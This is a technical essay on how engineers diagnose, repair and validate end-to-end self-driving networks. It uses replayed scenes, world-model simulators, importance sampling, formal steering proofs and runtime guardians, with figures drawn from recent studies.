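An explanation can still be useful as a warning. In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) added noise, fog and lighting changes to the images given to an earlier Alpamayo model. The path changed 5.3 times as much when the explanation changed as when the explanation stayed the same. This doesn't show that the change in explanation caused the change in path, since the altered images could have disturbed both.

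In the 100 cases from *Drive the Thoughts* with reliable explanations, 26 paths did not match the explanation, and 7 of those were unsafe. Of the 74 that matched, 2 were unsafe. An alarm that detected every mismatch would have caught 7 of the 9 unsafe paths, but 19 of its 26 alarms would have been for safe ones. Someone would also have had to remove the unreliable explanations first, as the researchers did by hand.

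### Replaying the event

Engineers can learn more about the cause by editing the recorded scene and running the network again. For the missed pedestrian, they can remove the van, brighten the images or give her a lighter coat, one change at a time. If the network stops for her in the brighter images, the dusk contributed to the failure. This method works on a pure network and doesn't depend on any explanation the network produces.

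Manalu and colleagues used this method to test explanations. They edited out the object cited in a model's explanation, such as a stopped lorry, and ran the model again. The new explanations no longer mentioned the object, which is encouraging, but the model's new path didn't always match its new explanation.

Replaying a drive with the scene altered can identify the conditions in which a network fails, which is often enough to choose new training data. It doesn't identify which parameters are wrong, so engineers can't correct the fault directly as they would a line of code. The results also depend on how realistic the altered scene is.

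### Whether the repair worked

Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, repaired nearly the same fault. They reconstructed 140 real scenes in 3D and added a parked vehicle and a pedestrian who stepped out from behind it. Each scene also had a matching version without the pedestrian. They then trained three driving models to copy a rule-based expert in the training scenes. After each round, they generated more scenes of the kinds the model still failed in.

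After five rounds, the collision-free rate of one model, ReCogDrive, rose from 39% to 77% in test scenes. Most of the gain came from slowing down before reaching the parked vehicle. The share of cases in which the model braked harder after the pedestrian appeared rose from 4.5% to only 18.5%, so the repair might not help much when someone steps out where there is no parked vehicle.

When Luo and colleagues left the twin scenes out of the training, the model learned to brake whether or not there was a pedestrian. This gave it a much higher collision-free rate, 94%, but it made little progress on clear roads.

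The result also depended on the kind of test. The repair raised AutoVLA's collision-free rate on fixed recordings from 26% to 58%. But in simulation, the repaired model hit the pedestrian in 75% of runs, up from 36% before the repair. Two more rounds of training, this time with the model driving in the simulator, reduced this to 12%.

On a test track with a real car and a dummy, ReCogDrive passed safely in one of five trials before the repair and four of five after it. The version that did best in simulation passed safely in only two of five. Five trials per version are too few to be sure of much. If the original and repaired versions were equally good, a gap as large as one pass against four in the repair's favour would appear about one time in ten.

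For a known fault, a company can run far more tests than this. By the 3/λ rule, 3,000 varied reconstructions without a collision would show with 95% confidence that the network fails in fewer than one in 1,000 such encounters, provided the reconstructions are realistic. ReCogDrive was far from passing such a test, since even its best version hit the pedestrian in 5% of simulated runs.

### What else the repair changed

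Showing that a repair broke nothing else is much harder, because the damage could be anywhere. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) uses the term "negative flip" for a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. A network can improve on average and still have many negative flips. *MUSCLE* (2024) found more of them in language models when an update brought a smaller overall gain.

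Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *ContinualDrive*, measured something similar in driving. They trained two research planners on seven groups of real driving scenarios in sequence and tested the updated versions in simulation. An update to one planner, PlanTF, changed a pass to a failure or a failure to a pass in 26% to 29% of the scenarios outside the group it was being trained on, but the overall pass rate in those scenarios fell by only 0.6 to 6 percentage points. Over 12 training runs, later updates turned 116 passes into failures and 117 failures into passes on groups PlanTF had already learned, so the average hardly moved.

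Some of this is chance. Two versions of PlanTF trained by the same method on the same data, but with different random numbers, gave different results on 4 to 13 of 56 scenarios. This is a concern for a safety case because retraining can change which situations the car handles.

An open-loop test, which uses recorded scenes, would have missed much of the damage. Li and colleagues found that 6 of the 12 final PlanTF versions did better than the original in such a test, but all 6 scored worse than the original when they drove in simulation.

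Mixing old examples into the new training data helps a great deal. The other planner, Diffusion Planner, originally passed 48 of the 56 scenarios. After one series of updates, it failed 28 of those 48. When the training included stored examples from earlier groups, it failed only one. But that version scored slightly below the original on a larger set of 630 scenarios, a drop that had not shown up in the 56.

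Luo and colleagues saw a milder effect in models that work from camera images. After the pedestrian repair, they trained ReCogDrive to stop at stop signs. Its collision-free rate with pedestrians fell from 77% to 67% after two rounds, then recovered to 73%. The earlier repair also seems to have made stopping at stop signs harder to learn. The repaired model stopped before the line in 36% of cases, compared with 67% for the original model after the same number of rounds.

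None of these studies measured the networks that Tesla or Wayve puts on the road. Those companies have far more data and can test each release on far more scenarios, so their networks may regress less. But they can't infer from a better average that a release is no worse, and the easiest way to apply old road evidence to a new version requires being almost certain that it is no worse.

### The same problems in modular systems

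The planners that Li and colleagues tested take lists of objects as input, not camera images. These planners are the planning part of a modular system, so the results count against learned modules as much as against end-to-end driving.

Modular systems also have faults that belong to no single module. Atakishiyev and colleagues note that errors accumulate as they pass from one module to the next. A detector might place the pedestrian slightly too far from the road, and the prediction module might then forecast that she will wait. Each error could be within its module's tolerance, so an engineer reading the log would find no obvious source of the failure. A fault can also belong to no single module when the interface between modules leaves out something that matters, as in Elluswamy's example of the birds' leg movements.

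Repairing one module can also cause problems in another. When engineers update a driving system's perception model, the driving policy may no longer work properly with its output. *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine* (2026) explores ways to restore compatibility without retraining everything downstream.

How much a modular design helps therefore depends on what passes between the modules. If the detector outputs positions in metres, engineers can test a new version against labelled recordings and leave the planner unchanged. They still have to test the whole system in simulation, because the planner may depend on patterns in the old detector's output. If the modules exchange learned numbers that no one can interpret, most of the advantage disappears.

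### What a guardian adds to diagnosis

A guardian mainly limits the harm from faults, but it also helps engineers find them. Whenever it blocks a path, it can record which rule the path broke and which object the path came too close to. If the network proposed an unsafe path once in 10,000 hours of driving, a fleet of 1,000 robotaxis driving ten hours a day would produce about one such record a day, usually without a crash. A sudden rise in blocked paths after an update would also be an early sign that the new version is worse.

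Engineers have to separate these recordings from false alarms. If the guardian also blocks a safe path once every 100 hours, the same fleet would produce about 100 false alarms a day for each real fault. The guardian records nothing when it misses the same pedestrian as the network, so it is least useful for finding the most dangerous failures.

A guardian's record also shows what was wrong with the path, but not why the network chose it. For the pedestrian behind the van, the record would show that the path came too close to her, and engineers would still have to replay the scene to find out whether the dusk, the coat or the van caused the error.

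## Simulation and learned world models as evidence

Replaying an altered scene helps engineers explain a known fault. On a larger scale, it can also find faults before release, since a company can simulate 100,000 near-collisions without endangering anyone. To test an end-to-end network, the simulator has to produce realistic camera images. Several companies now generate these images with a world model, a neural network that predicts how a driving scene will develop.

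### From a recording to a test

Suppose engineers want to know whether a network stops for a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked van. With a world model, the test goes like this:

1. The engineers choose a recording of a real drive past a parked van and give the world model the first second or two.
2. They change the scene, for example by adding the pedestrian or turning day into dusk.
3. The driving network takes in the images and outputs a path.
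4. A small program moves the simulated car along that path for a fraction of a second.
5. The world model generates the images that the cameras would record from the car's new position. Steps 3 to 5 repeat until the encounter is over.
6. A scoring program checks whether the car hit the pedestrian, how close it came and how hard it braked.

In the *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) tests, the simulation starts 1.2 seconds before the critical event, and the network plans a new path every 0.53 seconds.

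When a recorded drive is replayed, the network gets the images from the original drive, whatever path it chooses. Gasgoo's *Is the World Model the Next Big Test* (2026) gives an example from Baidu Apollo, the Chinese robotaxi developer. If new software changes lanes a second earlier than the old software, real drivers nearby would adjust, but the recorded ones keep to their old paths, so the test no longer shows what would happen on the road.

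Engineers can also reconstruct a recorded scene in 3D and render it from new positions. This works close to the original route, but the images degrade further away because the cameras never recorded what was there. A world model fills in the missing parts with plausible content that may not match the real scene.

Many tests with world models are only partly closed-loop. In *Beyond the Benchmark*, the images respond to the car's movements, but other road users follow their recorded paths. The test may therefore include collisions that a real driver behind the car would have avoided by braking, or a real pedestrian by jumping back.

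*HelloWorld* (2026) describes a further problem with long simulations. After a few seconds, the world model generates images from its own earlier images, and the driving network chooses paths based on the generated images. Small errors in the output of either can make the inputs to both increasingly unlike their training data.

### How closely the simulators match the road

Wayve released its world model GAIA-3 in December 2025. *Wayve's GAIA-3 generative world model now available for autonomous driving validation* (James, 2025) reports that the model has 15 billion parameters, twice as many as GAIA-2, and that Wayve trained it on ten times as much data. Engineers can use it to turn an ordinary recording into a near-crash, to render a scene for a vehicle with different cameras, or to vary a scene's appearance in a controlled way.

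Wayve said that early studies found simulated results closely mirrored real driving, but James gives no figure for this. The only number is a fivefold drop in the rejection rate of synthetic tests, presumably the share of generated tests too flawed to use. That makes testing more efficient, but it doesn't show that a car would behave the same way on the road as in simulation. Wayve is working with the University of Warwick on DriveSafeSim, a government-funded project to validate the use of world models in safety evaluation, so it isn't yet settled whether they can be relied on for this.

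Tesla's simulator generates all eight of a car's camera views at once, at five megapixels each, and responds to steering and braking. *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (Elluswamy, 2025) includes one generated drive that lasts six minutes. Tesla also uses the simulator to rerun old failures. In one clip, an earlier network had passed too close to a pedestrian, and in the rerun a newer network moves over as soon as the pedestrian appears from behind a car. In another clip, engineers made a vehicle in the next lane cut across the Tesla's path. Elluswamy pointed to how consistent and realistic the videos look, but did not report the simulator's size or how often its results match what happens on the road.

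Waymo (2026) built its world model on Genie 3, a general-purpose model from Google DeepMind, and adapted it to generate lidar data as well as camera images. The demonstrations include a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac and an elephant. The announcement has no figures for size or agreement. Waymo wrote in its 2025 post on demonstrably safe AI that no amount of simulation can replicate what its cars encounter when they drive fully autonomously.

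In 2025 Waabi reported that its simulator, Waabi World, was 99.7% realistic, based on a comparison of how its truck drove in simulation and in the same situations on the road. That is impressive for ordinary driving, but crashes are so rare that a simulator could score 99.7% on average and still get most of them wrong.

Baidu hopes its own world model will replace some of its road testing. Each new version of its robotaxi software must currently drive 700,000 km with a safety operator and without any dangerous situation before it carries passengers. That takes about 17,500 hours at 40 km/h. By the 3/λ rule, a test of that length shows with 95% confidence that dangerous situations occur less than once in 5,800 hours, which is far short of 10 million hours.

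Images that look similar can affect a driving network differently. In *Testing Between the Test Cases*, Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) tried to reproduce the fog in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, with a standard formula. The result looked about right, but their steering network reacted far more strongly to it than to CARLA's own fog, so they dropped the formula. Researchers still often judge a world model by its images. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026), for example, reports two standard scores that measure how statistically similar generated images and videos are to real ones.

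*Beyond the Benchmark* used a better test, comparing a planner's output on real images with its output on the simulator's versions of the same images. The planned positions four seconds ahead differed by a median of 15 cm, and the decision to go or stop agreed in 99.0% of images. The paper also tested the recorded human path in the simulator. That path completed all 90 events, so the simulator itself was not causing the failures.

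This is good evidence that the images are realistic along the original path, but much weaker evidence about rare failures. A network that plans every 0.53 seconds makes about 6,800 plans an hour, so a 1% disagreement would affect 68 of them. Most of those disagreements would be harmless, but if one in a million led to a crash on the road that didn't appear in the simulator, there would still be one such crash about every 15,000 hours of driving.

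*Learning to Drive from a World Model* (2025) describes a network that learned to drive inside a world model and then worked in a real driver-assistance system. The generated scenes must therefore have resembled real roads in most of the ways that matter for everyday driving.

### Turning simulated crashes into a failure rate

Simulating ordinary driving would be wasteful because almost nothing happens in most of it. *ZYT-World* (2026) generates seven camera views at four frames a second on two graphics processors. Even if a driving network needed only four frames a second, simulating 30 million hours of driving would take 60 million processor-hours. Engineers therefore simulate mainly dangerous situations and weight the results by how often each situation occurs on the road. The estimated failure rate is the sum, over all situations, of how often each occurs per hour multiplied by the chance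 that the network fails in it.

Suppose a pedestrian steps out at short range once in every 2,000 hours of driving. Engineers simulate 100,000 such encounters of 20 seconds each, which comes to about 560 hours of simulated driving. A fleet would have to drive 200 million hours to have as many.

Runners are harder to avoid, so the engineers make half of the simulated pedestrians run. In 100,000 simulated encounters, the network hits 40 runners and nobody else. Runners are 25 times as common in the simulation as on the road, so each collision counts as one twenty-fifth of a collision. The estimated rate on the road is therefore 1.6 collisions per 100,000 encounters, or one in 125 million hours of driving.

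This method, called importance sampling, greatly reduces the testing needed, but its estimate depends on the weights. If one in ten real pedestrians is running, the network will hit one every 25 million hours. A company that has recorded a situation 500 times can estimate its frequency to within about 9%. If it has recorded the situation only once, the true frequency could easily be five times as high.

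Published statistics can mislead too. To show why simulation is useful, ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International reported in its article on GAIA-2 that Americans have a crash about once every 535,000 miles and that 0.064% of crashes involve hitting a tree. That implies one tree crash every 836 million miles, or about 3,800 a year nationwide. This seems far too low, and the 0.064% may count only fatal crashes. Engineers who used that percentage to weight simulation results would underestimate how often their cars hit trees.

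### Failures that never appear in the simulator

Weighting can't correct for a failure that never appears in the simulator. Take Mobileye's example of a network that fails once in a million hours because of 1,000 corner cases, each occurring once in a billion hours. Suppose the company fixes every failure that appears in its simulator without causing new ones. The simulator then shows no failures, but the real failure rate depends on how many of the corner cases the simulator misses.

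| Failure types the simulator misses | Failure rate in the simulator | Failure rate on the road |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | Once in 100 million hours |
| 10% | None | Once in 10 million hours |
| 30% | None | Once in 3.3 million hours |
| 50% | None | Once in 2 million hours |

To meet the target of one failure in 10 million hours, the simulator can miss at most 10% of the failure types. Running it longer doesn't help, because it would miss the same ones again.

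A company could estimate the share of failures its simulator misses by replaying failures from the road in the simulator, with the same version of the network, and checking whether the network fails again. If 29 out of 29 failures reappeared, the company could say with 95% confidence that the simulator misses less than 10% of them. But at one failure per million hours, collecting 29 failures would take 29 million hours of driving, almost as much as the 30 million needed to test the target directly.

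Older versions fail more often, so their failures are easier to collect. Tesla's library of past failures would be well suited to this check if Tesla ran the old network as well as the new one. If the old network no longer fails in the simulated scene, the new network's success there is weak evidence that the failure has been fixed. Because each test begins with a recorded failure, the check can show whether the simulator reproduces that situation, but not whether engineers would have thought to simulate it without the recording.

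A clean simulator record could also provide the prior confidence that reduces the road testing needed in Zhao and colleagues' Bayesian method. But the large reduction requires 90% confidence that the system meets a goal of one failure in a billion hours. In the example with 1,000 corner cases, the assessor would have to be 90% sure that the simulator had missed no more than one of them. That would be hard to justify from any of the published results.

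### Learning from the same data

The main objection to learned simulators is that they may have the same gaps as the networks they test. In his 2026 talk, Elluswamy called it fortunate that Tesla's world model can train on the same dataset as its driving network. But if an unusual farm vehicle never appears in that data, the driving network won't learn to recognise it and the world model is unlikely to generate it.

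The driving network and the world model can also learn the same error from the recordings. If cars waiting at side roads stay where they are in nearly all the recordings, the driving network will learn to drive as though they will wait, and the world model will generate cars that do. The tests will then seem to confirm that the driving network is right. This is the same problem as a common-cause failure between a network and its guardian.

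Some companies closely link the driving model and the simulator. Waymo adapts one foundation model to serve as its driver, its simulator and the critic that scores the driving. Wayve's *GAIA 2 Technical Report* (2025) says that GAIA-2 can generate a scene from a driving model's internal representation of it. If that representation omits a pedestrian, the generated scene may omit her too.

One remedy is to train the simulator on different data. Genie 3 learned from a large and varied set of videos before Waymo adapted it, so it can generate things that Waymo's cars have never encountered. This helps it simulate how an elephant looks and probably how it moves. It is less certain to simulate an elephant's lidar returns correctly, because Waymo had to train the model on lidar afterwards. The driver also isn't fully separate from the simulator, because part of it uses Google's Gemini model to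 understand rare situations.

A company can also use a simulator like CARLA, in which programmers specify the shapes, movements and lighting. Such a simulator has gaps wherever the programmers left something out, and these are unlikely to match the gaps in the driving data. But its images look less real, so a network may fail in it because of the graphics. Running the same network in two kinds of simulator would at least show where the results differ. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) makes a similar comparison between a generated world and one reconstructed from recordings, although both come from driving data.

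Comparing simulation with real driving is the most convincing remedy. In *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026), engineers used a simulator to choose safe conditions for a stunt, performed it with a real vehicle and compared the two. The real vehicle made the same rotation as the simulated one but reached 5.6 m/s, compared with 12.8 m/s in simulation, so their turning rates matched only after a correction for speed. The comparison also exposed a defect that neither set of runs had revealed by itself.

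*Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) calculates how much real driving such comparisons can save. It uses 138 real drives through intersections, each paired with a simulated copy, and 781 further simulated drives. It measures how far the simulated results differ from the real ones in the pairs, and uses that difference to correct the average from all the simulated drives. With unlimited simulation, the variance of the estimate falls to 1 − ρ² times its value with the real drives alone, where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated results.

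For the closest distance to another vehicle, ρ was 0.995, and the combined estimate was as precise as one from 807 real drives. In a similar test with a four-legged robot, ρ was only 0.07, and simulation barely improved the estimate.

The NVIDIA-led team stresses that this method estimates averages and doesn't deal with rare, severe outcomes, which are harder to estimate. Suppose the real and simulated cars fail equally often, and nine in ten of their failures happen in the same situations. The correlation between their failures is then about 0.9, and by a rough calculation, simulation can cut the real driving needed by a factor of about five at most. The company would again need a good number of real failures to know that the overlap was nine in ten.

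Calibration also applies only to conditions like those in which the company collected its data. The survey *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026) notes that world models and end-to-end drivers often do well on familiar data but much worse in a new city or with different sensors. Stanford HAI's *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* concludes that no existing benchmark gives policymakers an adequate basis for judging a world model in safety-critical use.

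### Proving a limit on steering errors

Simulation can test only a finite number of cases. A network that steers well in clear weather and in thick fog may still fail in lighter fog. Ghalan and colleagues, at Western Michigan University, used formal verification to cover everything between two such conditions with a single calculation.

Researchers trained four small networks to steer a simulated Tesla Model 3 in CARLA, two on a motorway loop and two on an urban road. On each road, one network trained only in clear conditions and the other also trained in fog, at night and in low sun. The networks controlled only the steering, while a separate program held the speed at 20 mph.

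At regular points along each road, the researchers rendered the same view in clear conditions and in fog. They then defined every mixture of the two images as

x(s) = x_clear + s(x_fog − x_clear)

where s runs from 0 for the clear image to 1 for full fog. They did the same for night and low sun.

Bound propagation takes a range of values of s and calculates, layer by layer, a range that the steering output can't leave. The calculated range may be wider than the true one but never narrower. The values of s were split into 16 intervals, and a steering range was calculated for each, to tighten the result.

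The researchers next decided how much steering error was acceptable. The car had 67 cm of room on each side of its lane. At a speed v, a small steering error δ lasting T seconds moves a car with wheelbase L sideways by about v²T²δ/(2L). With T set at 1.85 seconds, the car can tolerate an error of about 0.84 degrees. They certified a network for a condition if its steering, averaged over all points on the road, could never differ from its steering in clear conditions by more than this.

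| Network and road | Fog | Night | Low sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear-trained, motorway | Certified, stayed in lane | Not certified, left lane | Not certified, left lane |
| Mixed-trained, motorway | Certified, stayed in lane | Certified, stayed in lane | Certified, stayed in lane |
| Clear-trained, urban | Not certified, left lane | Not certified, left lane | Not certified, left lane |
| Mixed-trained, urban | Not certified, stayed in lane | Not certified, stayed in lane | Certified, stayed in lane |

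The calculation agreed with the simulated driving in ten of the twelve cases. In the other two, it was stricter because it included cases where the strength of the fog or darkness varied from point to point along the road. With ten possible strengths at each of 133 points, simulating every combination would require 10^133 drives. The calculation covered all the combinations in a few minutes on one graphics processor.

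On the urban road, the clear-trained network's average steering error was 69% of the limit in full fog and 37% in full low sun. At intermediate strengths, the error rose to 101% in fog and 187% in low sun. Ghalan and colleagues conclude that checking only the full-strength images would have led to certifying a network that leaves its lane.

That is a good argument for checking the mixtures, but it also shows a weakness in the criterion. The network left its lane in full fog and full low sun, where its average error was within the limit. An average over the whole road can hide a large error on one bend if an opposite error elsewhere cancels it. The images also come from fixed points on the road, so they may not show what the camera would record once the car had started to drift.

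The networks were also tiny, with between 5,152 and 101,888 artificial neurons. The motorway versions took in images of 84 by 28 pixels, about 2,000 times fewer pixels than one of Tesla's cameras records. The researchers kept the networks small because the calculation needs more computing as the network grows. The proof does not cover braking or avoiding other road users.

Even for these networks, the proof covers only mixtures of two rendered images. An equal mixture of a clear image and a thick-fog image may not look like light fog. The researchers also had to leave out rain because CARLA renders it with random variation. The method doesn't require anyone to drive the car, but it needs a simulator to supply the images, so the value of a proof about fog depends on how accurately the simulator renders fog.

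## Tests of guardians: what they catch and what they cost

Engineers can test a guardian without waiting for the driving network to fail, by feeding it bad paths in simulation or on a closed site and checking whether it blocks them. They also have to count the safe paths it blocks, because a guardian that never let the car move would block every bad path. Even if the network outputs a bad path only once in 10,000 hours, Mobileye's target allows the guardian and fallback to let through only one in 1,000 of those paths. Published experiments mostly show much smaller gains, and most of the guardians in them slow or stop cars that could safely have driven on.

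### Three requirements in conflict

In 2020, *Certified Control* argued that a classic guardian, which interprets the sensor data for itself, cannot meet three requirements at once:

- It should be verifiable, meaning small and simple enough for engineers to prove its code correct or test it exhaustively.
- It should be honest, meaning that it intervenes only when the main system's plan is dangerous.
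- It should be sound, meaning that it prevents collisions across a wide range of ordinary conditions.

Snow makes it hard for a simple guardian to catch every obstacle without braking unnecessarily. Lidar beams bounce off snowflakes, and the guardian can't distinguish those reflections from an obstacle. If it brakes only when at least 10% of the lidar points ahead are close, it will miss a motorcycle that accounts for only 5% of them. If engineers lower the threshold to catch the motorcycle, the guardian may stop the car on an empty road in heavy snow. Filtering out the snowflake reflections would solve both problems, but would probably make the guardian too complex to verify.

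This is an unproven judgement about design. The conflict should be milder for a car that drives only on motorways in good weather than for a robotaxi.

The MIT-led team instead requires the main system to supply evidence, called a certificate, that its plan is safe. To drive straight ahead, the main system selects lidar points showing that the lane is clear and leaves out those it has classified as snow. The lidar unit signs its readings cryptographically, so the main system can't invent any. The guardian checks that the points lie beyond the car's stopping distance and cover the whole lane without large gaps. If the main system has mistaken a fallen branch for snow, the certificate has a gap where the branch is, and the guardian rejects it.

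The team tried this on a one-tenth-scale car, with confetti for snow and plastic cables for branches. The guardian accepted the certificate in the confetti and rejected it when the main system had filtered out the cables. The guardian needed 82 lines of code, compared with 2,231 for the main system. With the same settings on a real road, it could rule out obstacles at least 90 cm wide at 96 metres, the stopping distance at 70 mph, so it would detect a car but might miss a motorcycle.

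A second certificate covered lane lines in camera images. On recorded drives, the guardian caught several errors by Openpilot, but Openpilot corrected them all within a few seconds. The check also failed when the paint was faded or other cars hid the lines. Each check took 0.18 seconds, too slow for a production car, and the team didn't measure how often the guardian was wrong.

*Certified Control* describes end-to-end networks as dangerous because their behaviour may be unpredictable outside their training data. Its method could still work with one, because the guardian doesn't rely on the source of the certificate being trustworthy. The network would need an extra output to select the evidence, since a path alone doesn't show that it is safe to follow. The method would be harder to apply to a camera-only car, because a single pixel, unlike a lidar point, doesn't show that the space in front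 of it is empty.

### A verified guardian that stops too often

In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) tested a classic guardian around TransFuser++, an end-to-end research network, in the CARLA simulator. The guardian finds obstacles by applying geometry to lidar data, without a neural network. Earlier work had proved that it detects any obstacle above a minimum height, which rises with distance. This gives a maximum speed at which the car can always stop in time.

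The older version of the guardian ignores lanes and brakes to a stop for any obstacle that comes too close. The new version takes the lane lines from the driving network. It brakes for obstacles in the car's lane, releases the accelerator for those in the next lane and ignores the rest.

To imitate a missed obstacle, the researchers recorded the network's commands on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present. They ran each combination ten times.

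| Design | Collisions, obstacle in lane | Routes finished, obstacle in lane | Routes finished, obstacle beside lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guardian | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Older guardian | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| New guardian | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

With an obstacle beside the lane, the runs that finished took about 15 seconds with either guardian, compared with 10.5 seconds without one. With an obstacle in the lane, the car didn't finish any route with either guardian, partly because the researchers ended each run once the car had stopped. In a separate test in another simulator, the guardian sent the obstacle's position to a different planner, which could then plan a new path. The car completed 29 of 39 routes.

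Ten runs without a collision are weak statistical evidence, since a guardian that failed in a quarter of runs would still have a 6% chance of avoiding a collision in all ten. The safety claim depends on the proof, which assumes that the sensors work. The proof also assumes that obstacles are stationary or moving away, so it would cover the stopped lorry but not the oncoming car.

The new guardian also depends on correct lane lines. If they are wrong, it may treat an obstacle in the car's path as being in the next lane and fail to brake. Bansal and colleagues argue that this dependence is acceptable because the network's obstacle detector doesn't depend on lane lines, and that a car with wrong lane lines is in danger anyway. But TransFuser++ produces both the lane lines and the obstacle detections from the same camera and lidar data, so the same problem could corrupt both. Making the guardian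 more honest, in *Certified Control*'s sense, also made it harder to verify.

### Guardians that use the network's own perception

*Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardian that goes further, getting most of its information about the scene from the network it checks. It also uses radar readings, which can reveal a solid object that the network doesn't recognise. Its five rules cover obstacles on the planned path, the speed limit, red lights, pedestrians and sharp steering at speed. If a driving command breaks a rule, the guardian replaces it with the nearest permitted command.

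They tested it in CARLA on 100 pairs of short routes. Both routes in a pair had the same hazard, but one used familiar objects and layouts and the other unfamiliar ones. On the unfamiliar routes, the guardian had these effects:

| Outcome, share of routes | Without guardian | With guardian |
|---|---|---|
| Collision with a pedestrian | 6.3% | 3.0% |
| Collision with a fixed object | 15.0% | 7.7% |
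| Collision with a vehicle | 4.7% | 3.3% |
| Driving too slowly | 72.3% | 92.0% |
| Route completed cleanly | 70.7% | 81.3% |

Timeouts also rose by 5 to 8 percentage points. The share of familiar routes completed cleanly fell from 93.3% to 92.3%, and on a second set of familiar scenarios it fell from 99.0% to 94.8%. The overall scores without the guardian came from a public leaderboard, not from new runs, so differences in set-up may explain part of the change.

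Preventing about half of the collisions is useful but falls far short of preventing 999 in 1,000. The guardian probably misses many hazards because the network has missed them too. Radar helped in one case where the network treated a painted wall as open road and accelerated towards it.

GM's design has a similar weakness. According to Agarwal, its guardrails can check drivable space and safety margins using the driving network's own object and map outputs. If the lorry is missing from those outputs, the guardrails may accept a path through it. Agarwal reports no tests of how often this happens.

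An older experiment, *SafetyNet* (2021), had better results. It put a rule-based fallback layer around a learned planner and reduced simulated collisions by 95%, close calls by 40% and uncomfortable braking by 92%. The planner's mistakes included cutting corners and misjudging the size of large vehicles. A geometric check can catch these if it has the right positions and dimensions. So a guardian doesn't have to make the ride less comfortable, although this one still left one in 20 of the simulated collisions.

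### When detecting a fault is not enough

In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) tested faults that don't necessarily cause a collision. In a simplified motorway simulator, they made the planner skip a required checkpoint, enter a restricted area or waste so much time that it couldn't finish the trip. They ran each design 108 times.

Guardians that checked only for immediate driving dangers detected none of these faults. With them, success rates were 40% to 48%, about the same as the 44% without a guardian. A guardian that also predicted whether the car could still complete its trip detected 59% of the faults and raised the success rate to 73%. The share of drives that entered a restricted area fell from 31% to 15%.

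The fallback had taken over in all 30 of this guardian's unsuccessful drives, so better detection alone would not have been enough to prevent the failures. In 24 of them, the car also broke a safety limit, such as the minimum distance to another vehicle. The fallback could only follow its lane and slow down, and 21 of the failures happened in dense traffic.

The guardian also rejected between 1% and 11% of acceptable commands, depending on how far ahead it predicted. These figures are uncertain because, judging from the reported averages, each setting was probably tested in only about six drives.

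*Connected Dependability Cage* tested guardians on a Volkswagen ID.3 in a car park. One monitor compared the objects detected by a camera network and a lidar network. When the car approached a box with a picture of a car on it, the camera network classified the box as a truck and the lidar network didn't detect a vehicle, so the car made an emergency stop. The monitor couldn't determine which network was right because it had only two to compare.

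Another monitor checked for scenes unlike the training data and stopped the car for a person lying on the road. After retraining, the system recognised the person and the monitor no longer raised an alarm. These two staged scenes show that the monitors can work on a car, but not how often they miss hazards or raise false alarms. The researchers also didn't test the switch to the backup perception system.

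### Learned guardians and Waymo's validation layer

Rules are easier to inspect than a learned guardian, but they may be worse at predicting crashes. *EvoEye* (Cheng, Briand and Xie, 2026) compared the two using Baidu's Apollo driving system in the CARLA simulator. The learned guardian is a small network, with about 25,000 parameters, that uses the outputs of Apollo's perception, prediction, planning and control modules to predict whether the car will crash within three seconds.

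Each monitor was set to raise false alarms at about 5% of safe moments. At a junction, the learned monitor flagged 65% of the moments before a crash, a rule based on time to collision flagged 35%, and one based on RSS flagged 2%. The learned monitor's first warning there came a median of 2.8 seconds before the crash, compared with 1.1 seconds for the time-to-collision rule. When vehicles cut in on a motorway, the learned monitor flagged 49% of the moments before a crash, and neither rule flagged any.

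The comparison favours the learned monitor, because it was trained on the same two kinds of scene used in the test. RSS is also meant to determine when and how a car should respond, not to predict crashes from another system's faulty perception. The result shows that a few simple distance rules can miss most of the danger, but for these reasons it doesn't show how well Mobileye's guardian works.

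Waymo has chosen a learned guardian. In August 2026, it described an AI-based validation layer that checks each proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws and acts as a "hard backstop" if the path breaks a limit or risks a collision. The layer uses techniques such as reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI.

This weakens the claim that engineers can certify a guardian because it is simple. Some of the physical limits may still be formulas that engineers can prove correct, but engineers can't review the learned parts line by line. In *Certified Control*'s terms, Waymo appears to have given up verifiability to make the guardian more honest and sound. Its safety case therefore needs measurements of how often the layer accepts a bad path, and how often it does so for the same reason the driver proposed that path. In its post, Waymo gives neither figure and doesn't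 say whether the layer has its own sensors or training data.

A complex guardian can still be easier to test than a driver. It only accepts or rejects a path, so engineers can test it on stored scenes and paths, as they would a detector. They can also leave it unchanged when they retrain the driver. These are reasons to gather statistics on a separate guardian, but they don't justify trusting it before those statistics exist. Guan and colleagues note that public evidence for end-to-end driving still consists mainly of benchmark results, even though developers can add such guardians without giving up end-to-end learning.

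### One needless hard brake in 1,000 hours

Cheng and colleagues' monitor receives data 20 times a second. If it runs a check each time, it runs 72,000 checks an hour, or 72 million in 1,000 hours. If a single false alarm is enough to make the car brake hard, and the company will tolerate one needless hard brake in 1,000 hours, the monitor can give only one false alarm in 72 million checks.

The monitor's results at the junction show what happens to missed hazards as the false-alarm rate falls.

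| False-alarm rate per check | False alarms in 1,000 hours | Dangerous moments missed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.6 million | 35%, measured |
| 1% | 720,000 | 75%, measured |
| 1 in 72 million | 1 | about 99.98%, extrapolated |

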